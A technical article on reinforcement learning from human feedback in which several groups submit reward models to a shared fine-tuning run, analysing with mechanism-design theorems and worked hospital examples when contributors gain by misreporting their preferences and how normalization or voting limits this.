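# Strategic submission of reward models to a shared fine-tuning process

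## What it means to submit a reward model to a shared fine-tuning process

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its responses match what people want. People compare pairs of responses, and a developer trains a scoring function (a reward model) on their choices. The developer then trains the language model further, or fine-tunes it, to produce responses with high scores. Usually one developer runs all three steps and pools everyone's comparisons. In a shared fine-tuning process, several groups (the contributors) each train their own reward model and submit it to an operator, who fine-tunes a single language model using all the reward models. Every contributor then uses that language model, though they want somewhat different things from it.

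A contributor that knows how the operator combines the submissions may benefit from submitting a reward model that misstates its preferences. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) model this as a game and prove that misstatement usually benefits the contributor if the operator charges nothing. They use mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules that give self-interested people a reason to tell the truth.

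### Training a reward model from comparisons

A contributor starts with prompts, pairs of responses to each prompt, and a judge's mark on the better response of each pair. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparison, links those marks to scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{e^{r(x,y)} + e^{r(x,y')}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

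Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. If one scores higher by 1, its chance of being chosen is 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the data, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number instead of text, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

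Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The size of a difference represents how reliably the judge picks one response over the other, and the later stages of RLHF treat it as strength of preference.

The comparisons cover only a few of the effectively unlimited number of responses a language model can produce. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a reward model therefore has to generalize to unseen responses, to unseen prompts, and to people who gave no judgments.

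### Fine-tuning with a penalty for drift

A reward model is only a proxy, and a language model trained too hard against it goes wrong in recognizable ways, such as repeated text, sudden changes of language or fluent reasoning that ends in a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore penalize drift from the reference model, the language model as it stood before this round of fine-tuning. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

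$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the new model gives response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's probability. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. It grows large when the new model often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give.

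With several contributors, the simplest aggregation rule adds up their scores. Let $R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$ be the total reward, where $w_i$ is the size of group $i$, or 1 if the operator ignores size. The operator looks for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

with a penalty weight $\beta > 0$. This problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $\beta$ and changing the sign turns it into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - R/\beta$. Now let $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$. The quantity to minimize equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}/Z$, minus $\log Z$, and the operator's choice of $\pi$ has no effect on $\log Z$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions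 coincide. The best model is therefore

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times the exponential of its total reward divided by the penalty weight. (Notation varies. Halpern and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the penalty weight, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

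Suppose two hospitals share a model, and the reference model is equally likely to give a brief or a detailed answer to some question. The first hospital scores the detailed answer 2 points higher, and the second scores the brief one 1 point higher, so the detailed answer's total score is 1 point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the fine-tuned model gives the detailed answer 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with $\beta = 0.5$ and falls to 62% with $\beta = 2$. The hospitals favor different answers, and the model favors the first hospital's because that hospital reported the larger gap.

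The formula assumes that the language model can represent any distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum. Real training only approximates this ideal. Theorists still use the formula because it lets them work out how a changed submission affects the result without training a model.

### The order of moves

In the game studied by Sun and colleagues, the operator first announces an aggregation rule and a payment rule. The aggregation rule turns the submissions and the reference model into one fine-tuned model. The payment rule sets what each contributor owes, given all the submissions, and these payments may all be zero. Each contributor sees both rules and then submits a reward model $\tilde r_i$ and a group size $\tilde w_i$. Its true reward model $r_i$ and true size $w_i$ are private, and the operator knows only an upper limit on sizes. The operator then trains the model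 and collects the payments, each only once.

Each contributor judges the result by its true reward model, whatever it submitted. Its valuation is the expected true reward of the responses that the fine-tuned model gives,

$$v_i(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y),$$

which a contributor can estimate by sampling responses and averaging their scores. A group of $w_i$ people counts this $w_i$ times, so its utility is $u_i = w_i v_i(\pi) - p_i$, where $p_i$ is its payment. The submitted $\tilde r_i$ steers the training and the true $r_i$ measures satisfaction with the outcome, and a contributor controls the first freely.

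A contributor is truthful if it submits its true reward model and, where the operator asks for one, its true size. A misreport is a submitted reward model that differs on purpose from the true preferences. Exaggeration is the misreport that widens the gap between the scores of liked and disliked responses. A rule is strategyproof (economists also say "dominant-strategy incentive compatible") if

$$u_i(\text{truth},\ \text{others' submissions}) \;\geq\; u_i(\text{any misreport},\ \text{others' submissions})$$

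for every contributor, every set of true preferences and everything the others might submit. That is a strong demand. It frees contributors from guessing about one another, since honesty is a best choice even when everyone else lies. A rule is approximately strategyproof if a misreport can gain a contributor at most some stated amount $\varepsilon$. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same pair of definitions for people who submit comparisons.

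Social welfare is the sum of the contributors' true valuations, $\sum_i w_i v_i(\pi)$. In Sun and colleagues' game, the operator tries to maximize social welfare minus the drift penalty, which it can do only if the submissions are truthful. A strategyproof rule can still be useless, as it would be if the operator ignored every submission and returned the reference model.

Sun and colleagues assume that all members of a group share one reward function, but a hospital's staff will disagree among themselves. If the hospital pools their comparisons and fits a Bradley–Terry model, it has already aggregated their preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda score, the probability that a random member prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. A contributor's "true preference" in the game may therefore be the result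 of an implicit vote among the group's members.

### Why submit a model, and what the operator gives up

Fine-tuning is expensive, and groups with similar core values have little need for separate language models, so sharing one saves money. The case for submitting reward models instead of raw comparisons rests largely on privacy and expertise. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, consider hospitals and financial firms, where comparisons can encode proprietary criteria, expert judgment and an institution's own decision boundaries. The institution may be unwilling or unable to release these data, but it can still train a reward model where they are held and let others use the scores. In their system, the reward model also stays with the contributor, and the operator sends it a response and receives a score.

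Federated learning, which trains shared models on data that stay with their owners, has several variants of this setup. *Federated Agent Optimization* (2026) lists methods that pool preference or reward models across participants, and one that keeps rewards local and pools the language models instead. In FedBiscuit, described in *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026), clusters of similar participants jointly train reward models, which then vote on which of two responses counts as preferred. The vote discards how much higher each reward model scores one response than the other, information that most of the other designs keep.

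An operator that accepts a reward model does not receive the individual labels behind it. With raw comparisons, the operator can remove a suspicious judgment, have another judge compare the same pair, or look for contradictions. It can also choose which pairs people see. In the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, each person receives a fixed list of examples and can answer only 0 or 1 to each, whereas a reward model comes with no such list.

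Scores also show how strongly a contributor prefers one response to another. A single comparison is one bit, so strength of preference shows only in how often one kind of response wins over many comparisons. A contributor that submits a reward model directly sets the gap between two responses' scores, and that gap appears in an exponent in the closed-form solution. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeler can still do great damage when operators collect comparisons instead. Operators can limit the scores by normalizing them. Sun and colleagues require scores to be non-negative and to have either a fixed sum or a maximum of 1. In the system of Lu and colleagues, each contributor subtracts its own mean score and divides by its own standard deviation, and the operator has to trust both figures.

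Normalization can give reward models unequal influence even when contributors are honest. Bradley–Terry training does not fix the overall level of the scores, so a model that scores two responses 0 and 1 fits the comparisons exactly as well as one that scores them 9 and 10. Scaling each model to a maximum of 1 leaves a gap of 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second. An arbitrary constant can therefore give the same judgments ten times the weight in the total. Rescaling every model to run from 0 to 1, as Sun and colleagues did in their experiments, removes the effect of this constant, but a contributor can still change any score between the endpoints.

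A reward model also scores responses that nobody compared. If the operator holds the comparisons, its own training procedure determines those scores in the same way for every group. A contributor that trains its own model can match its real comparisons perfectly and still set the other scores as it likes. The operator cannot tell from an odd score alone whether the contributor distorted it deliberately or the model failed to generalize to an unfamiliar response.

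Because of these differences, a theorem about one kind of submission may not hold for the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists the two problems separately, with Sun and colleagues as its example for submitted reward models and Kleine Buening and colleagues for reported preferences.

### Who has proposed such arrangements

Sun and colleagues imagine a platform that sells fine-tuning to the departments of a company, or to hospitals in one city with different specialties, and splits the cost among them. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) uses reward functions to represent advertisers. For example, when a user asks how to learn an instrument online, one advertiser sells lessons and another sells instruments, and each scores candidate replies by how well they serve its business. The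 paper's auction, MOSAIC, re-weights sampled replies instead of fine-tuning a model, but it targets the same closed-form distribution and approaches it as the number of samples grows.

Lu and colleagues work with models that process images. In their example, two contributors look at the same driving scene, and one wants a full description while the other wants a short hazard warning. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) treat countries and demographic groups as contributors and use opinion surveys as a proxy for their preferences.

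| Proposal | What the contributor hands over | What the operator does | Models strategic behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A reward model and a group size | Fine-tunes on the weighted sum | Yes |
| Soumalias and colleagues | Scores for a batch of candidate replies | Re-weights the candidates and draws one | Yes |
| Lu and colleagues | Standardized scores on request | Fine-tunes, consulting one chosen contributor per response | No |
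| Srewa and colleagues | Scores from 0 to 1 for each generated response | Fine-tunes, giving more weight to poorly served groups | No |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Comparison labels on a fixed list of pairs | Estimates each person's rewards, then computes a policy | Yes |

No documented deployment has several groups with differing preferences submitting reward models to one shared fine-tuning run. Sun and colleagues call their setting a potential scenario. They tested it on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with invented group sizes and two reward models, which in one task scored harmlessness and humor. The closest existing example is probably the Environments Hub run by the AI company Prime Intellect, which has more than 2,500 training environments from over 400 contributors. The company offers these environments for the further training of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Each environment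 contains a dataset, the software to run it and scoring rules. Prime Intellect has used community environments to train its own model, INTELLECT-3, so outsiders already supply scoring functions to a shared run. But those functions mostly check whether a model has completed a task in areas such as coding or mathematics, and they do not represent a group's preferences. Commercial services such as Fireworks AI let customers write a reward function, but each customer trains their own model and so has no other groups to compete with.

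Perhaps for this reason, much of the work on models with many stakeholders assumes that stakeholders are honest. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, give each stakeholder a reward function and formally assume that the scores are genuine, leaving strategic behavior to later work. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, find the same assumption in most methods that adjust the weight of human raters during training. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, treat errors in stakeholders' scores and weights as random noise that averages to zero. Averaging will not remove a contributor's deliberate distortion, because it is biased in the direction the contributor wants.

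The assumption that groups report honestly can shape the design of a fine-tuning rule. Srewa and colleagues' rule gives more weight to groups whose past scores are low, so that the model does not neglect them. With their settings, a group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's receives about 2.7 times the weight. This correction is sensible when groups are honest, but a group free to choose its scores could gain the same extra weight by reporting less satisfaction than it feels.

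## Working out what a contributor gains by distorting its reward model

Suppose the operator adds up the submitted scores, charges nothing, and trains the model to the closed-form optimum. A contributor can then calculate how each score it submits changes the model and how much it would gain from a false score. The calculation takes one derivative and shows that honest scores are almost never a contributor's best choice, even when the operator caps the scores.

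### How one score moves the model

Let $\tilde r_i(y)$ be the score that contributor $i$ submits for response $y$ to some fixed prompt. The fine-tuned model gives $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,\tilde r_i(y) + O(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $O(y)$ is the size-weighted total of everyone else's scores. If the contributor raises its score for a single response $z$, only the expression for $z$ grows. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so $z$ takes probability from every other response in proportion to how common that response is:

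$$\frac{\partial \pi(y)}{\partial \tilde r_i(z)} = \frac{w_i}{\beta}\,\pi(z)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[y=z] - \pi(y)\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[y=z]$ equals 1 when $y$ is $z$ and 0 otherwise. The contributor judges the change by its true scores. Multiplying each change in probability by $r_i(y)$ and adding up gives

$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial \tilde r_i(z)} = \frac{w_i}{\beta}\,\pi(z)\,\big(r_i(z) - v_i\big).$$

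A contributor gains by raising its submitted score for any response it likes better than the average response it now gets, and by lowering the score for any response it likes less. It therefore has a reason to push each score to the top or bottom of the permitted range. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, its best submission gives 1 to every response whose true score is above some cutoff and 0 to every response below it. The cutoff is the average true score of the responses the contributor ends up with, so it depends on what the others submit.

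A cruder distortion is to multiply all one's scores by the same factor $c$. Adding up the derivative over all responses gives

$$\frac{dv_i}{dc} = \frac{w_i}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r_i).$$

A variance is never negative, so a larger factor never hurts the contributor, whatever the other contributors submit. It helps as long as the contributor still prefers some of the model's responses to others. Overstating the group's size has the same effect, because the formula uses only the product of size and scores.

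### A worked example with three answers

Two hospitals share a model. The cancer hospital likes detailed answers, the trauma hospital likes brief ones, and both find a medium-length answer nearly as good as their favorite. For detailed, medium and brief answers, respectively, the cancer hospital's true scores are (1, 0.8, 0.3) and the trauma hospital's are (0.3, 0.8, 1). The reference model gives each answer a third of the time, the penalty weight is 0.2, and both hospitals have size 1.

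If both hospitals are honest, the totals are (1.3, 1.6, 1.3). The medium answer's total is 0.3 higher than the others, so it is $e^{0.3/0.2} \approx 4.5$ times as likely as either of them. The probabilities are about (0.154, 0.691, 0.154). The cancer hospital's value is $0.154 \times 1 + 0.691 \times 0.8 + 0.154 \times 0.3 = 0.754$, and the trauma hospital's is the same. Social welfare is 1.507, and subtracting the drift penalty of 0.053 leaves a net welfare of 1.454.

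The brief answer is worth 0.3 to the cancer hospital, below its average of 0.754, so the hospital gains by reporting a lower score for it. Suppose it submits (1, 0.8, 0). The brief answer's probability falls from 15% to 4%. The cancer hospital's value rises to 0.816, the trauma hospital's falls to 0.720, and net welfare falls to 1.440.

If the trauma hospital exaggerates too and submits (0, 0.8, 1), the model gives the medium answer 91% of the time and each hospital gets 0.786. Both are better off than when both were honest. But net welfare falls to 1.426, because the drift penalty, which neither hospital counts, almost triples to 0.146. The harm is to whatever the operator wanted to protect by keeping the model close to the reference. Any misreport that changes the model lowers net welfare here, because honest submissions lead the operator to the one model with the highest net welfare.

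Once the cancer hospital's average has risen to 0.816, the medium answer's 0.8 is below average, so the hospital can gain more by lowering that score too. Submitting (1, 0, 0) gives the cancer hospital 0.868 and the trauma hospital 0.451. The risk is that the trauma hospital reasons the same way and submits (0, 0, 1). The model then hardly ever gives the medium answer, and each hospital gets 0.651, well below what they would have got by submitting honestly.

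| Cancer hospital submits | Trauma hospital submits | Cancer hospital's value | Trauma hospital's value | Net welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8, 0.3), honest | (0.3, 0.8, 1), honest | 0.754 | 0.754 | 1.454 |
| (1, 0.8, 0) | (0.3, 0.8, 1), honest | 0.816 | 0.720 | 1.440 |
| (1, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.8, 1) | 0.786 | 0.786 | 1.426 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0.8, 1), honest | 0.868 | 0.451 | 1.235 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.224 |
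| (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 0.798 | 0.798 | 1.392 |

The last row is an equilibrium, meaning neither hospital can gain by changing its submission alone. Each gives the maximum score to the medium answer, as a compromise, because the other's submission has put its own favorite out of reach. The model then gives the medium answer almost every time, which suits both hospitals but moves the model furthest from the reference.

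### When some misreport is bound to pay

Sun and colleagues prove two theorems that show how general this is. In both, groups submit reward models, the operator maximizes social welfare minus a drift penalty, and there are no payments. The drift measure doesn't have to be the KL divergence, but the penalty must be a convex function $f$ of the ratio $\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$, averaged over the reference model's responses. The theorems also assume that the fine-tuned model gives every response positive probability, and they don't cover the obvious strategy of overstating the group's size.

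Theorem 4.2 deals with a contributor whose lowest score is above zero. If the contributor has at least two different scores, some misreport gives it strictly more than honesty does, whatever the others submit. When the operator fixes the maximum score at 1, the contributor only has to lower its score for the response it likes least. The proof starts from a condition that every optimum meets,

$$\sum_j w_j\, r_j(x) - f'\!\left(\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right) = \mu \quad \text{for every response } x,$$

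with the same constant $\mu$ throughout: the reward for giving $x$ slightly more often, minus the extra penalty for doing so, must be equal across responses. When the total reward of the least-liked response falls, its probability has to fall, and the other responses gain what it loses. The contributor likes all of them at least as much, and at least one of them more.

Some operators instead require each contributor's scores to add up to 1. A contributor that lowers the score of its least-liked response must then raise another score, and Sun and colleagues have it raise its favorite's by the same amount. The favorite becomes more common and the least-liked response rarer. The responses in between either all become more common or all become rarer. Any probability they lose goes to the favorite, and any they gain comes from the least-liked response, so the contributor benefits either way.

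By Theorem 4.2, honest reporting is optimal only for a contributor that gives every response the same score. Such a contributor has no preference between models, so it cannot gain by misreporting.

A contributor whose lowest score is already zero cannot lower it further, and Theorem 4.3 covers this case. It needs a smoother penalty (strongly convex, with a continuous second derivative) and uses the quantity

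$$t(z) = \sum_x \frac{\big(r_i(z) - r_i(x)\big)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}{f''\big(\pi(x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model that results from honesty. With a maximum score of 1, honesty is not optimal if some response has a true score strictly between 0 and 1 and $t(z) \neq 0$. Under the KL penalty, $f(u) = \beta u \log u$ and $f''(u) = \beta/u$, so the sum collapses to

$$t(z) = \frac{r_i(z) - v_i}{\beta}.$$

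This is the bracketed term from the earlier derivative, divided by the penalty weight. Honest reporting can be optimal only if the contributor has no intermediate scores or if each of them exactly equals the contributor's average.

When scores must have a fixed sum, a negative $t(z)$ is again enough for the contributor to gain from a misreport. A positive $t(z)$ is enough only if the contributor can take the points it adds to $z$ from a suitable second response. Under the KL penalty, this second response must have a positive score no higher than that of $z$, and the model must give it less often than $z$.

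Sun and colleagues argue that these conditions will very often hold, and the KL case supports this, since an exact tie between a score and an average would be a coincidence. The exception for contributors with no middling scores matters more. A group that only sorts responses into acceptable (1) and unacceptable (0) already submits the extreme scores that the derivative shows to be best. Under the KL penalty and a range of 0 to 1, reporting honestly is this group's best choice whatever the others do.

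Neither theorem gives the size of the gain. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a standard measure called regret, which is the most a party can gain by misreporting while the other submissions stay fixed. When its partner is honest, the cancer hospital's regret is $0.868 - 0.754 = 0.114$. If the hospital's true scores had been (1, 0.8, 0), it would have received 0.804 by reporting honestly and 0.816 from its best misreport, again (1, 0, 0). A profitable misreport would still exist, as Theorem 4.3 requires, but it would gain the hospital only about 0.01.

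The closed-form solution makes regret easy to compute for a short list of responses, because designers can rank them by true score and try each cutoff. For rules that a neural network learns, designers usually have to search for the best misreport by gradient ascent. An and Du warn that a weak search can miss it and make the rule look more resistant to misreporting than it is.

### How much normalization helps

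Without normalization, a contributor could multiply its scores by a thousand, and the model would give its favorite response almost every time. With scores between 0 and 1, a contributor of size 1 can multiply the odds of one response against another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, compared with staying out. That factor is 2.7 when the penalty weight $\beta$ is 1, but 148 when it is 0.2, as in the hospital example. Normalization therefore protects the other contributors much less when the operator lets the model drift further.

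The incentive to distort remains, because the contributor still chooses the scores inside the range. No score in the hospital example ever exceeded 1.

The operator could go further and rescale every submission to run from exactly 0 to 1. The cancer hospital's honest scores would then become (1, 0.714, 0) and the trauma hospital's (0, 0.714, 1). The operator would in effect be doing the first round of exaggeration itself, and net welfare with honest contributors would fall slightly, from 1.454 to 1.447. The cancer hospital would still gain by misreporting, since honesty would give it 0.771 and submitting (1, 1, 0) would give it 0.792. That gain of 0.021 is down from 0.114, and the best misreport would now overstate the hospital's liking for the compromise instead of understating it.

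Lu and colleagues' system standardizes each reward model's scores, but this fixes only their mean and standard deviation. With thousands of responses to score, a contributor can still widen some gaps between scores and narrow others while keeping both values fixed.

### How much harm one contributor can do

In the hospital example, the misreports reduce net welfare by at most about 16%. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct cases with much larger losses. They study people who submit comparison labels, but they assume in their proofs that there are enough comparisons for the operator to recover each reported reward function exactly. Each person in effect submits a reward function, so the examples also apply to submitted reward models. The scores are weighted sums of known features of a response, and in these examples the operator ignores drift.

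Proposition 3.3 establishes that two published aggregation rules are not strategyproof. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximizes a cautious estimate of the contributors' total reward, which with perfect information is simply the total. Two contributors face two responses, $a$ and $b$:

| | Response $a$ | Response $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor 1, true score | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Contributor 2, true score | 1/2 | 0 |
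| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Contributor 1, misreported score | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after the misreport | 1/2 | 3/4 |

When every contributor submits honestly, the rule selects $a$. If contributor 1 instead falsely reports that $a$ is worthless to it, the rule selects $b$. Contributor 1's true value then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

The other rule, MaxMin-RLHF, selects the response that is best for whichever contributor is worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues keep the same responses and the same misreport, but contributor 2 now values $a$ at 1/2 and $b$ at 3/8. Honest submissions again select $a$, which gives both contributors 1/2. After the misreport, contributor 1 appears to get nothing from $a$, so the rule switches to $b$. Contributor 1 then gets 3/4 and contributor 2 gets 3/8. The total rises from 1 to 9/8, but the worst-off contributor,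 whom the rule is meant to protect, gets less than before.

Proposition 3.4 shows how one contributor can destroy nearly all of the value. Suppose there are eleven contributors. Ten of them value response $a$ at 0.1 each and response $b$ at 0. The eleventh values $a$ at 0 and $b$ at 0.01. Response $b$ also scores high on a feature that no contributor values, perhaps a style of formatting. Honest reports total about 1 for $a$ and 0.01 for $b$. The eleventh contributor now claims to value the irrelevant feature as strongly as the rules permit. This lifts the total for $b$ just above the total for $a$, so the operator selects $b$. True welfare falls from about 1 to 0.01, while the eleventh contributor gains 0.01. Shrinking the 0.01 brings the loss as close to 100% as one likes.

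This worst case depends on each of the ten honest contributors using a tenth of the strength that the rules allow while the eleventh uses all of it. If the ten had preferences as strong as the rules allow, the total for $a$ would be about 10, and one misreport could not overturn it. Scaling every reward model to a maximum of 1 would give the same protection, but it would hide from the operator how mild the ten preferences were and turn the eleventh contributor's true 0.01 into a 1.

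In Kleine Buening and colleagues' model, the contributor can change scores only by changing the features' weights, so it needs the irrelevant feature. A contributor who submits a general reward model can give $b$ a high score directly.

### Scores compared with votes

Contributors can also exaggerate when they submit comparisons, but they soon approach the limit of picking the better response every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the common practice of pooling everyone's comparison labels and training on them without regard to who gave which. Someone whose true reward gap between two responses is 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, but could answer as if the gap were 3 and pick it 95% of the time.

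Their Corollary 3 shows that if a contributor answers as if all its scores were multiplied by some factor, its benefit from the finished model keeps rising with the factor. No report is therefore optimal, because a more exaggerated one would always do better. The result assumes that scores are linear in known features, that each contributor's share of the labels is the same on every question (a choice between two responses), and that the model later faces the same mix of questions as in training.

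At its limit, this exaggeration means picking the preferred response every time. Under Corollary 1, pooling is strategyproof when everyone already answers this way. Each question becomes a vote, and the votes for a response determine the probability that the model chooses it. A contributor controls only its own vote on each question, and voting for a response never makes the model less likely to choose it, so the honest vote is best whatever the others do. Real labelers are somewhat random, but the pooled model approaches this strategyproof limit exponentially fast as they become more decisive.

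A contributor can gain much more by exaggerating scores than by exaggerating labels. In one example, two equally sized contributors disagree about a pair of responses, with true gaps of 1 in opposite directions. If both are honest, each response is equally likely, whether the operator pools noisy labels or adds up scores with a penalty weight of 1. If one contributor exaggerates without limit in its labels, it votes for its favorite 100% of the time instead of 73%, and the favorite's pooled share rises from 50% to 63%. If it instead submits scores and claims a gap of 10, the total gap becomes 9 and the model gives that contributor's favorite 99.99% of the time.

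An operator that receives reward models could apply this lesson by ignoring the size of the gaps. It would run each reward model on pairs of responses, record only which response scores higher, and count votes, so inflating a gap would have no effect. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise reduce each preference to a direction to build a family of strategyproof rules.

The operator loses information in exchange. In the hospital example, the cancer hospital ranks the answers detailed, medium, brief, and the trauma hospital ranks them in reverse. All three pairs of answers are tied, so the operator has no reason to move the model away from the reference, and each hospital gets 0.7. With honest scores, each would have gotten 0.754, because the operator would have learned from them that both hospitals find the medium answer nearly as good as their favorite.

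Voting also protects less against misreporting when the model can choose among more than two responses. Pooled comparisons then act like a Borda count, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning*. In a Borda count, a voter can hurt a strong rival to the voter's favorite by ranking that rival below options the voter likes less. Kleine Buening and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport. The problem doesn't arise in Corollary 1, where the model is evaluated on the same two-way choices that people voted on. A language model that composes its own answers is closer to the Borda case.

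### What a contributor has to know about the others

Some of these misreports work blind, and others require a good guess about what everyone else will submit.

| Misreport | What the contributor must know about the others | Can it do worse than honesty? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all scores, or overstate the group's size | Nothing | No |
| Lower the score of the least-liked response | Nothing | No |
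| Push middling scores to the top or bottom of the range | Their total score for each response | Yes |
| Subtract another contributor's scores from one's own | That contributor's reward model | Yes, if the guess is wrong |
| Claim to value an irrelevant feature | How strongly they feel, and which other responses have the feature | Yes |

An operator should first expect misreports that require no knowledge, and normalization prevents only some of them. It stops a contributor from multiplying its scores, but not from overstating its group size, which the operator would have to check by other means. A cap on the maximum score also doesn't stop a contributor from reducing its lowest score.

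The hospital example shows why middle scores are riskier to change. Submitting (1, 0, 0) is the cancer hospital's best choice if the trauma hospital submits honestly. If the trauma hospital instead submits (0, 0.8, 1), the same submission gives the cancer hospital 0.673, less than the 0.720 it would get by submitting honestly. A cautious contributor that knows little about the others would lower its worst score and keep its middle score unchanged.

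Sun and colleagues tested a misreport from the fourth row in their language-model experiments and found that it benefited the contributor when contributors were charged nothing. The contributor submits $c\,r_1 + (1-c)\,r_2$, where $r_2$ is the other group's reward model and $c$ is greater than 1. If the groups are equally large and the other group is honest, the total becomes $c\,r_1 + (2-c)\,r_2$. At $c = 2$, the other group's reward model drops out of the total. If both groups misreport this way with $c = 2$, the distortions cancel and the total is $r_1 + r_2$, as if both had been honest.

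A contributor can work out the others' total score for each response without seeing their submissions. To do this, it needs the response probabilities of the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and of an earlier model, $\pi$, that the operator trained on the same groups. Inverting the closed-form solution shows that $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals the total score of each response, up to a constant that does not matter. The contributor then subtracts its own earlier submission to get $O(y)$, which is all it needs to find its best cutoff.

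## Predicting how far contributors will go when distortion has a cost

The calculations so far assumed that contributors could change their scores without penalty or effort, so the best misreports were at the top or bottom of the permitted range. A contributor that risks a fine, or has to back up its scores with evidence, will usually stop before reaching those limits. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning, predicts how far people will alter their data to suit a published rule.

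### Changing one's features to fit a rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with a school that considers the number of books in an applicant's home, because children from homes with many books do better at school. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody will read. In the paper's model, a decision-maker publishes a rule $f$ that gives every set of features either $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject). A person with true features $x$ then presents

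$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \big[\, f(x') - \mathrm{cost}(x, x') \,\big].$$

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the best response for someone the rule would reject is to switch to the lowest-cost acceptable features if that costs less than 2. Everyone else does best by keeping their current features.

Suppose a school wants students whose true score is above 50, and applicants can raise their scores with test tricks that teach nothing, at a cost of 0.1 per point. If admission is worth 2 to them, they will add up to 20 points. A published cutoff of 50 would therefore admit everyone whose true score is above 30. With a cutoff of 70, only applicants whose true score is above 50 find it worthwhile to reach the cutoff, so the school admits exactly the students it wants.

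Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted cutoff is nearly optimal whenever costs are separable, meaning that each set of features has a assigned value and the cost of moving to a higher-valued set is the difference between the two values. The decision-maker can find the right cutoff from examples with known true labels. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did little gaming and the assumed costs were wrong.

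### From features to reward models

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025), a survey of the field, covers only people who alter their features. It leaves out people who submit false labels, who are closer to contributors who submit false reward models. Applying the theory to reward models is therefore an argument by analogy.

The best-response formula carries over easily. For a fixed list of responses, a reward model is a list of numbers, much like a set of features. The contributor's valuation of the fine-tuned model takes the place of acceptance, and a contributor of size 1 submits the scores that maximize

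$$v_i\big(\pi(\tilde r_i, \text{others})\big) - \mathrm{cost}(r_i, \tilde r_i).$$

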